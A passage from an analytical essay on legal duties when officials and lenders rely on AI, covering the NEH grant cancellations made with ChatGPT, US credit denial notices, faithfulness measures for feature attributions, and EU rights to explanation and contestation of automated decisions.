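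Government lawyers tried to blame ChatGPT for any discrimination. McMahon replied that officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". This seems plainly right, and it meant she did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's explanations were faithful to its computation, because the case depended on how officials had used them. Fox removed much of the remaining doubt when he agreed in his testimony that the Colfax film was related to DEI, because "It's focused on a singular race."

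The equal protection question is before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The challengers have a separate appeal there over the administration's closure of NEH offices and programmes, and ACLS expected the court to hear that appeal on 29 May 2026.

The government's obvious argument against McMahon's equal protection ruling is that officials sorted projects by the people they were about, whatever the race or sex of the scholars who received the money. An appeal court could decide that this does not classify any person by race. But the challengers are better placed than the Haitians in *Mullin*, who had to infer a motive from the President's remarks, because Fox had typed terms such as "Black, Indigenous, People of Color" and "Gay" into a list of search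 terms. Even if the equal protection ruling fell, the other two grounds would be enough to keep the cancellations from taking effect.

### Does the person who signs have to think?

McMahon concluded that officials made the government responsible for ChatGPT's text by using it. But in her view, McDonald did not make DOGE's choice his own by lending his name to the letters, and she called his signature "a fig leaf". These conclusions are compatible because a person can be answerable for words he barely read without having made the decision that the law required him to make.

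In 1936, in the first of its four rulings on the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court considered how much thought the law requires of an official. Firms there complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their rates without hearing or reading any of the evidence or arguments. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held that, if this was true, they had not received the hearing the statute required. "The one who decides must hear," he wrote. An examiner could take the evidence, and junior officials could sift and analyse it, but the person who made the decision had to consider the evidence himself.

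On this reasoning, a model may summarise a file for an official, but she must do more than sign. It is hard to prove that an official did no more than that. When the case returned in 1938, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the huge record and read the firms' brief. The Court declined to ask whether that was enough, and in 1941 it largely stopped challengers from questioning officials about their thinking. Officials must still consider the evidence, but one who ignores it will usually get away with it unless, like McDonald, he has admitted in an email that somebody else is deciding.

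Australian judges have been more explicit about what considering something involves. In 1994 Robert Tickner, the minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned the building of a bridge to Hindmarsh Island for 25 years. Ngarrindjeri women had objected that it would damage a sacred place. The statute required him to consider the representations people had made, but some of the material was in sealed envelopes marked for women only. To respect this, he had a female adviser read it and talk to him about it. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court held that he had not considered the representations, because this required "an active intellectual process" of his own, even though staff could sort and summarise material for him.

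He had a far better reason for not reading the envelopes than most officials will have for not reading what a model has written or summarised. If even that reason did not excuse him, an Australian minister could hardly rely on a model's output to conclude that nothing in the representations mattered.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the same court asked whether a decision can exist if nobody has made up their mind. The tax office sent a taxpayer a letter that seemed to offer to settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum of about A$839,000. He paid it. The tax office then demanded more interest and told him that the letter had been a mistake. An official had entered some details into a computer system that generated the letter, and apparently had not checked the result. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision to waive the interest, because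 a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it.

In this case the rule protected the tax office, though it may look like a protection against thoughtless machines. The taxpayer lost because there was no decision behind the official letter, which he had no way of knowing. An agency that relies on a model could use the same argument to disown any letter it came to regret. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change now that machines make some or all decisions. His view seems fairer, at least when someone has relied on the letter. Officials would still have to think, because a court could accept that a decision exists and then strike it down because the official hadn't considered the matter.

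In 2024 Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported that Nevada was having Google build a tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. The tool would draft a decision from a hearing's transcript and documents, and a human referee would check it before it went out. Officials hoped to cut the writing time from hours to minutes. The referee has heard the case, so the arrangement satisfies the 1936 rule more easily than NEH's did. But she may do much of her weighing of the evidence while she writes, and a confidently worded draft gives her a conclusion to agree with before she has formed her own. A mistake about the facts could be particularly hard to correct in court, because Nevada's courts generally defer to the referee's factual findings.

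### How much human involvement is enough

The law professor Frank Pasquale takes the strict position that officials cannot delegate the thinking itself. The strongest argument for this may be that officials benefit from writing out their own reasons, and can easily miss that benefit when they receive a finished justification. But officials have always signed what their staff drafted, so a ban on signing other people's reasoning would prohibit most of what governments do.

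*Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by Ascher and Lewis, argues that American law already imposes a more modest requirement, some real human involvement when agencies make general rules. The paper responds to a DOGE proposal to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Under that proposal, a person would have 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. Department of Transportation officials have also planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules in minutes or even seconds.

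Ascher and Lewis rely on several existing duties. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the relevant material people submit before it adopts a rule. Courts have warned that relying on badly skewed staff summaries of comments may breach this duty, and a model's summaries can be skewed too. Agencies that use mathematical models must explain their assumptions and methods, so an agency that uses a language model should presumably have to explain why it trusts the results. The law also disqualifies an official whose mind is "unalterably closed". Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has proved this about a person, but they suggest that a model might be incapable of changing its answer, depending on its prompt.

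They admit that the extreme case may never arise. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies will still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work, and the many AI-drafted repeals that were expected had not appeared when they wrote. They leave open how involved officials must be when they use AI less aggressively, which is the question most agencies will face.

Shapiro and Murphy's point about long explanations is a problem for any such minimum. If the head of an agency never reads the hundreds of pages she signs, it seems odd to require her personal attention only when a model has drafted them. The best answer is probably that many people work on a traditional draft. An economist has considered the costs and a lawyer the statute, even if nobody has considered the whole. When a model writes everything, no person may have considered any of it. A sensible minimum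 would therefore require someone competent to have checked each important part, though not necessarily the person who signs.

Another law professor, Adam Samaha, has offered a partial defence of rubber-stamping. It has some merit when the first stage is more reliable than the second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets 2% of routine cases wrong. A hurried reviewer catches half of these mistakes but also overturns 3% of the correct decisions. The final error rate is 1% plus 2.94%, or nearly 4%, so her review has almost doubled the number of mistakes. It would be better for her to sign without looking and spend her time on harder cases.

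That argument only works if someone has measured the error rates against a right answer. At NEH, nobody had tested ChatGPT on grant descriptions, and a test would not have meant much without a definition of DEI. Discretionary decisions generally have no right answer, so it is hard to show that the first stage is reliable enough to rubber-stamp.

Officials can also use a model to scrutinise a decision. Ascher suggests that models may be good at setting out competing views and finding weaknesses in draft rules, provided that officials can meaningfully check their work. McDonald could have asked a model for the best case for keeping each grant, with the full application attached, and shown Fox its answers. A model's ability to argue for either side is useful here, though it makes an answer-first explanation poor evidence. But the official has to be willing to change her mind. If she asks for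 objections only so that the model can rebut them, she will just get a longer defence of the decision she had already made.

### What to keep when a model has helped

A signed letter looks the same whether the official spent a week challenging the model's drafts or approved the first one unread. The record is the obvious place to check. Any output that the official read and used clearly belongs in it. The prompt should be included too, because an answer such as "Yes" can't be properly interpreted without the question.

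Ascher and Lewis want agencies to explain how they chose and developed a model, how they prompted it, how they checked its outputs and why they consider the results reliable. A court can only test such an explanation against the underlying material, so the record should contain at least the following:

- **Prompts.** This means the full wording, along with any standing instructions and the documents that the model received. Fox's prompt revealed the words "at all", the missing definition and the demand for an answer before an explanation.
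- **Versions.** The agency should record the exact model, its settings and the date. Without these, nobody can reliably rerun the decision.
- **Outputs.** The agency should keep every run, including those it discarded, and any chain of thought that the supplier makes available.
- **Edits.** A history of changes between the model's draft and the signed version should identify who made each change and when.
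- **Checks.** The agency should keep any tests of the model's accuracy, and a note of cases in which officials disagreed with it.

An official's edits to a single draft may not show whether she weighed the evidence herself. She may change nothing because the draft was good, or change a great deal only because she disliked the style. Her record across many cases is more informative. An official who has approved 500 drafts in a row, each within a minute of opening it, has probably not been weighing the evidence. A court would also learn something from a record showing that an official had reversed the model's conclusion several times, and why.

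Agencies are likely to object that this would expose confidential deliberation. That objection has some force for exploratory questions, but much less for text that becomes the agency's reasons, because courts already refuse to protect internal advice that an agency has expressly adopted. The amount of material is a weaker objection, because software can save prompts and outputs automatically. But agencies would have to keep officials from doing this work through personal accounts or on apps that delete messages, as Signal did for Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald.

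## Credit denial notices: a legal duty to state the factors actually used

Private employers in the United States usually do not have to explain their decisions, but lenders do. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, a lender that refuses credit has had to give the applicant an adverse action notice that states the specific principal reasons or says that the applicant can ask for them. An American bank that refused a loan with a letter like NEH's, citing only its "needs and priorities", would be breaking the law.

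Congress had two purposes in requiring these notices. A Senate committee reasoned that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their denials. Congress also wanted the notice to show applicants where they fell short, so that they could improve their finances or correct a mistake in their records. Both purposes depend on the stated reasons being true. Otherwise, a lender that refused a woman because of her sex could write "insufficient income", and she might spend a year trying to earn more.

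### What a notice has to contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets the detailed rules in Regulation B, and its *Comment for 1002.9* gives the official interpretation of the part about notices. The reasons in a notice must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must name every factor that was a principal reason.

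The lender has to give the actual reason even if it looks odd. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile", which an applicant may not see as related to repaying a loan. Courts reviewing an agency would ask whether such a reason made sense, but the notice rule requires only that it be the real one. The rule is about as close to a pure faithfulness requirement as the law gets, and it has applied to automated scoring for decades.

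The duty is otherwise modest. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. But a lender can't blame an incomplete application if it had enough information to decide, and it can't just pass on the key factors behind a credit score it obtained from another company. If it refused someone because of overdue debts, the notice must say so.

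### The circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if it did not accurately describe their actual reason.

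Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, in a Federal Register notice (2025) covering 67 guidance documents. It gave the same three reasons for all 67: it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong enough interest in relying on the old guidance. It said that much of its guidance went beyond the law, but did not claim that either circular had. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

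The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars only interpreted a duty that comes from the statute and Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues noted in November 2026 that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation all still stood. In an article for lawyers, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2025)) explains how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

A later change to Regulation B also did not alter the notice duty. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the change removed the "effects test" from the regulation on 21 July 2026. Under that test, a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group. The regulation still bars lenders from treating people differently because of a protected trait. Applicants who suspect discrimination now depend more on finding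 out the lender's real reasons, so accurate notices arguably matter more.

Enforcement is a bigger worry than the text of the law. The bureau announced in the Federal Register that it would enforce only where a statute required it to, although other regulators and the states share some of its powers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has issued a framework for banks' use of AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint from Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group objects that the framework ignores the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. It wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The law already requires lenders to explain refusals, so the audits would probably make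 more difference.

### How a score becomes a reason

A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. To explain a low total, the lender has to decide which factors were low, and that depends on what it compares them with. The official interpretation describes two acceptable baselines: the average among all applicants, and the average among those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

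Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scorecard has only two factors:

| | Payment history | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 27 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 15 | 12 |
| Average of applicants near the pass mark | 28 | 26 |
| Shortfall against those near the pass mark | 8 | 11 |

He falls furthest short on payment history when compared with all applicants, but on debt when compared with those who only just passed. This can happen because most applicants pay their bills on time, while those who barely pass often have a few late payments too, so his poor payment record is less unusual among them.

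Both answers are accurate, and the regulation permits both. It also permits any other method whose results are substantially similar to either one, which is a weak constraint when the two can disagree. The choice of baseline does little harm in this example because the notice has room for both factors. If the scorecard had fifteen factors and the notice had only four lines, the baseline could determine whether the notice listed debt.

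The comparison with people near the pass mark seems more useful to someone who wants to apply again. They average 54 points in total and he has 35, so he needs up to 19 more. The comparison with all applicants includes people who passed easily, and he doesn't have to match them. Neither comparison shows which factor he could improve fastest.

A scorecard adds up points, so 11 more points for debt raise the total by 11 whatever the applicant's payment history. Once the lender has chosen a baseline, there is little room to dispute how much each factor contributed. In many machine learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Lenders that use these models often turn to feature attribution to find their reasons, and then need a way to check whether the attributions are faithful.

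### Three measures that disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the measures from Olivares's imaginary file, test the list of factors that a notice would name. Sufficiency is the fall in the score for refusal when the tester keeps only those factors, and comprehensiveness is the fall when the tester removes them. A third measure, infidelity, tests the attribution numbers themselves:

infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where lower is more faithful.

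Here s(x) is the score for refusing application x, I is a change to the application and φ is the set of attribution numbers. The product φ·I is the fall in the score predicted from these numbers, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over many changes.

The third measure doesn't settle the disagreement between the other two, because it can contradict either of them. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model of four factors, which could stand for payment history, debt, length of credit history and recent loan applications. Removing a factor means replacing it with a baseline value. With all four factors at the applicant's own values, the score for refusal is 20. Removing one factor at a time lowers the score by 12 for payment history, 3 for debt, 2 for length of history and 1 for recent applications.

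Explanation A gives the four factors exactly those numbers: 12, 3, 2 and 1. Explanation B gives them 2, 4, 3 and 1, and explanation C gives them 2, 1, 4 and 3. Each explanation then names its top two factors:

| Explanation | Factors named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Payment history, debt | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | Debt, length of history | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
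| C | Length of history, recent applications | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on one measure. A has no infidelity because it correctly predicts the effect of each single change. But A comes last on sufficiency because its two factors, payment history and debt, give a score of only 1 without the other two. C comes first on comprehensiveness because removing its two factors leaves only payment history and debt. B comes first on sufficiency because its two factors give a score of 7 on their own, the highest of the three pairs.

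A would probably help an applicant most, because correcting his payment history would remove 12 of the 20 points against him, and neither B nor C mentions that history. But this is a judgement about what he needs from a notice, and it can't be derived from the formulas.

### The choices inside a faithfulness test

Shanklin and colleagues divide every such test into three choices: which altered applications to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. For infidelity, the tester uses a range of altered applications, counts a small gap between prediction and outcome in the explanation's favour, and averages the results. For comprehensiveness, the tester uses only one altered application, with the named factors removed, and a larger fall in the application's score counts more in the explanation's favour.

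Even the last choice can matter a good deal. A measure called faithfulness correlation also compares the attribution numbers with changes in the score, but it checks only whether larger numbers go with larger changes. Exaggerating the effect of every factor tenfold would leave an explanation's correlation unchanged but make its infidelity very high.

They describe eight published measures in these terms and argue that the measures disagree because they test different claims, so the disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. To settle which claim a list of factors expresses, people have to look at its form, its purpose and the rules that govern it. Their analysis covers only attributions and lists of factors, so it doesn't directly apply to a model's written reasoning.

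### Wells Fargo's procedure

To try out the approach, Shanklin and colleagues examined a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022 and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works as follows:

1. The lender groups related inputs into factors that a notice can name. Several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
2. It chooses a reference profile that the model would approve.
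3. It starts from the reference profile and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. It averages the results for each factor over every possible order of switching.
4. It names the factors with the largest averages.

The averaging in the third step gives each factor's contribution, called its Baseline Shapley value. These contributions always add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the reference profile.

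The law requires the reasons to come from factors the model used, and the lender can't omit a principal one because it is embarrassing. Shanklin and colleagues also think the legal setting favours a reference profile close to the line between approval and refusal, since a notice explains why the lender did not approve the application. The Wells Fargo researchers' method allows this, but they illustrated it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input. With that profile, someone who narrowly missed approval would learn how he differed from an excellent customer. This is a good practical reason to choose a profile near the line, but the legal support is weaker, because the regulation equally permits a comparison with all applicants, including those the lender refused.

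How to treat factors that act together remains open. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to his risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent loan applications add 2.5, each on its own. Averaging over the orders in which the lender can switch the factors gives each of the first two a score of 2, because whichever is switched second gets the whole 4. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists missed payments and recent loan applications.

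Yet reducing only his credit use would lower his risk score by 4, more than fixing either problem on the notice would. If the lender had the wrong figure for his credit use, the notice would give him no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if a credit history is short or credit use is heavy, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives neither factor any weight, although together they cause the whole penalty. Averaging does better here because it gives each factor 2.

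"Principal reason" could mean the factor with the largest share of responsibility or the factor whose correction would help most, and the regulation doesn't specify which. In the first example, the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, which the CFPB would tolerate, but a lender whose model uses dozens of factors could not. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule and leave the other two choices in the bank's test for later work.

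### A lender with an interest in the answer

The discussion so far assumes a lender that wants to find the right reasons but is unsure how. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider a lender that would rather not be challenged. A developer looking for bugs wants an explanation to reveal the model's faults, but a bank facing a possible discrimination claim does not. The bank doesn't need to lie, because it can choose among several defensible explanations.

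The same prediction can be explained in many different ways. Four standard attribution methods gave four different accounts of one model's prediction about the same person. On a public set of German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different explanations per person of the form "you would have succeeded if this had been different". In a made-up example with two groups of people, switching the reference data from one group to everybody moved nearly all the weight from one factor to another. Switching between the two scorecard baselines has a similar but milder effect.

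A lender can also influence the explanations by choosing a different model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on the same medical data and found that they agreed on 94% of their predictions, but that their attributions could differ even for patients on whom they agreed. This is weaker evidence of a problem, because two models may reach the same answer in different ways, and faithful explanations should then differ. More worryingly, they also found that the attributions for a model that identified breast cancer with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same type of model trained on random labels. A plausible attribution therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything meaningful.

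Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. Shanklin and colleagues are more hopeful. They think an explanation is definitely faithful or unfaithful once someone has specified what it claims. The two views are compatible as long as nobody has specified this, which is roughly the situation under Regulation B. A regulator could reduce a lender's freedom by requiring it to choose its explanation method and baseline before using a model, and to apply them to every applicant. This would stop the lender from picking the most convenient reason for each applicant, but not from choosing a method that suited it in general.

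Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. She can check whether the explanations match the model only if she can run it on applications of her choice, and with that access she can look for discrimination without the explanations. This approach is right for a regulator, but an applicant can't run the bank's model, and a notice may be the only thing that prompts him to check whether the bank has recorded his debts correctly.

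### If a language model decides or writes the notice

Banks have started letting AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026).

In the simplest case, a scorecard makes the decision and a language model only writes the notice. If the lender gives the model the ranked factors and asks it to put them into plain English, another program can check that the draft names all of those factors and no others. If the lender gives it only the application and the word "refused", the model can only fill in likely factors. An applicant refused for an unusual reason would probably be given a common one instead, and the notice would break the rule even if it was well written.

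Lenders that decide in stages could easily make this mistake. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant passed the scorecard but a loan officer then refused the application, the notice must give the factors the officer reviewed, even if the scorecard also counted some of them. If the score fell in a grey band and the officer refused the application after further review, the notice must give reasons from both stages. A language model given the complete file can't identify which stage was decisive unless someone specifies it.

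The rule is harder to apply when a language model makes the decision. The CFPB's interpretation deals with scoring systems, which have listed factors, and with human judgement, where the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. A language model that reads an application and answers "refuse" has no list of scored factors and isn't a person. The lender must still comply, because the general duty to describe the factors actually considered or scored applies to every refusal. But every word of the application, including the applicant's name, goes into the model's calculation, so in one sense every word is considered. The lender therefore needs to identify which parts made enough difference to count as principal reasons.

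The model's own account can't be relied on to show which factor mattered more, as the loan experiment on religion showed. The lender could instead measure how much each factor affects the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses an application in 90 of 100 runs. When the lender replaces the applicant's debts with those of someone who only just got a loan, the model refuses in 30. When the lender replaces his payment history instead, the model refuses in 80. Debt is then clearly the stronger reason, regardless of the model's explanation.

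This is expensive, and it makes the difficulties with baselines worse. A lender can average the points of applicants near the pass mark but not their letters and bank statements, so somebody has to write or select the replacement text, and a different choice may produce a different principal reason. A lender that wanted a particular answer would have even more ways to get it than Bordt and colleagues described.

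Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to tell customers when AI plays a part in decisions that affect them, show them all the data it used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant could then find a wrong figure even if the denial notice didn't mention it. But an applicant given a lot of data will still want to know which of it led to the refusal.

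A lender could avoid much of this by using the language model only to extract facts from documents, such as income and missed payments, and leaving the decision to a scorecard. The reasons would then come from the scorecard in the usual way. If the model misread a payslip, the notice would faithfully report low income as the reason, and the applicant would have a good chance of spotting the mistake. Bias would be harder to detect if the model interpreted ambiguous documents less favorably for some groups than for others, because each notice would accurately give the reasons for a score that was already too low.

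## What a person needs in order to contest an automated decision

An applicant who receives a false reason for a refusal will probably use her appeal to contest it. Suppose a woman claims help with her rent from a benefits office that uses a language model to decide. The model refuses her claim, and the office writes that her monthly income of €1,900 is above the €1,500 limit. She earns €1,400, but the office has added a one-off €500 payment for old overtime. She needs six weeks to collect her payslips and a letter from her employer. The office corrects the figure and runs her file through the model again, but it still refuses her claim.

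According to the file, she also lives with a partner who has a salary. The man was actually a lodger, and he moved out a year ago. This entry was enough to make the model refuse, and proof of his new address would have removed it, but nobody had told her that the entry mattered. The office can now record that it considered her appeal and rejected it. She might have done better if she had been given no reason, because she would have had more cause to ask for the whole file and check every entry.

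Her income may never have affected the answer, in which case the office gave her a false reason. Or the income and the partner may each have been enough for a refusal, in which case the stated reason was true but correcting the income could not help her. An explanation meant for an appeal should therefore include every ground that would have been enough by itself. The office could have discovered the problem by running the model once more with only the income changed, to €1,400. Olivares was luckier, because TSA's first email gave its real reason.

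### Explanation rights in EU law

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can obtain grounds for challenging it and have it reconsidered. In the EU, contestability depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) guarantees at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. If legislation authorises the decision, it must contain its own safeguards. The woman claiming rent support would probably have to find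 her right to contest the decision in that legislation.

Article 15(1)(h) has no such gap. It lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in any decision of this kind.

Companies can try to escape both articles by splitting the work between them. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a German bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would owe her an explanation, and it usually would not have the information SCHUFA had to give one. Freiesleben, Meding and König point out in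 *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that the ruling gives "decision" a broad meaning in credit scoring. An official who nearly always follows a model's recommendation looks like a similar case, though the Court was not asked about one.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on an AI system's output, even if a person took the decision. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used for public benefits and credit. The decision must significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't add a right to have the decision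 reconsidered.

It is hard to tell when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general starting date is 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the current timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, which affects uses such as credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendment does not change it, so on its wording it has applied since August 2026.

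But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. A company could argue that no Annex III system will legally be high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, and that lawmakers would have postponed the right too if they had wanted to delay it. They justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late, and an organisation hardly needs a technical standard to explain a refusal. The company's argument still has some force, because the postponed part also exempts some of the listed systems, so the list alone doesn't determine which ones are high-risk. Until a court decides, applicants would be wise to rely on the GDPR where they can.

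If a system was already on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The benefits office might therefore argue that it owes the woman nothing under Article 86 until then, and a bank that never changes its old system might never have to comply.

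### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on what an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked about the assessment, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. Yet the information it gave her indicated that her credit was very good.

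In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough to CK. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although it had told her nothing more. She sued again, and a Vienna court asked an expert what information she needed. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

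The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A plausible account of how credit agencies usually work would not satisfy it. An account of equal weighting would also fail if that weighting produced a good score and the phone company had received a bad one. If the two scores differed, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had reached the score the phone company received.

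A bare formula may describe the calculation perfectly, but it fails because most people could not understand it, and the GDPR requires information to be concise and intelligible. The Court of Justice rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason, but it also held that complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining. It suggested telling the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. That would have given the woman with the lodger what she needed, provided that somebody chose the right change.

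The Vienna judge also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was true. Otherwise, the judge feared, any organisation could give false information and make the right useless. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or hold that CK must be able to check the explanation herself. Its answer on trade secrets came closest to requiring such a check.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country may not decide the matter in advance. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and may release all, part or none of it.

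A regulator that sees the formula may also notice that the explanation doesn't match it. But this procedure starts only when the organisation claims that it has secrets to protect. An organisation that gives a plausible but false explanation and claims no secrets doesn't have to hand over anything unless the regulator uses its general power to investigate. So the ruling sets a demanding standard for explanations but leaves most people with little means of checking whether the one they received meets it.

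### Which changed facts help a challenger

The Court's suggestion resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". It is easy to produce, doesn't require looking inside the model, and makes sense to most people. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask how much it helps someone who wants to challenge a decision.

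They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count a review or a rerun as a form of revocation. The information has to be compelling, but it only needs to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. Overturning the decision takes stronger evidence. The woman's payslips met the lower standard, since the office did look again.

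Most research on counterfactual explanations concerns recourse, or helping people get a better result next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got him an interview. This is useful advice if the rejection was right, but it gives him no grounds for challenging it. To challenge it, he would want to know whether a different race, sex or age would have changed the result, and he can't act on any of these before his next application. One explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

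Counterfactual explanations are most promising for contesting discrimination. If an applicant can show that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, that may be enough by itself. Other cases require more evidence. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. To build a case, he had to show that a better test result would have got him an interview, that his disorder explained the result, and that the disorder didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same score might not.

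Testing one trait at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were both. With n traits, each with one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three traits and 1,023 for ten.

Sometimes a counterfactual reveals an assumption that doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is a vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. The prediction is probably wrong for him, even if the model is right about 95% of patients. To explain why, he needs to know that the prediction depended on his diet, and he needs to know a fair amount about iron.

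Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, she could calculate that hers already was and notice the error. But the bank might just as easily tell her about some other change that would have got her the mortgage. It would be simpler to send her a copy of the record and ask whether it is correct.

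Many counterfactuals are true at once, so the decision-maker can choose which one to give. An employer that wants to avoid trouble can tell a rejected applicant that he would have got the job with a PhD, which may be true but doesn't help him. Bordt and colleagues found that lenders have much the same freedom when they choose feature attributions. Huang and Grote would therefore let the person ask the model several questions of her own. The woman refused rent support could have asked first about an income of €1,400 and then, if still refused, about living alone.

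Huang and Grote acknowledge that repeated questions can reveal other people's data or allow someone to copy the model, so the number of questions has to be limited. Someone who doesn't know which facts matter may waste them, so Huang and Grote suggest providing help from case workers with legal and technical knowledge. The limit is even tighter for a language model, because each question may require running the model many times.

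### What a counterfactual can prove

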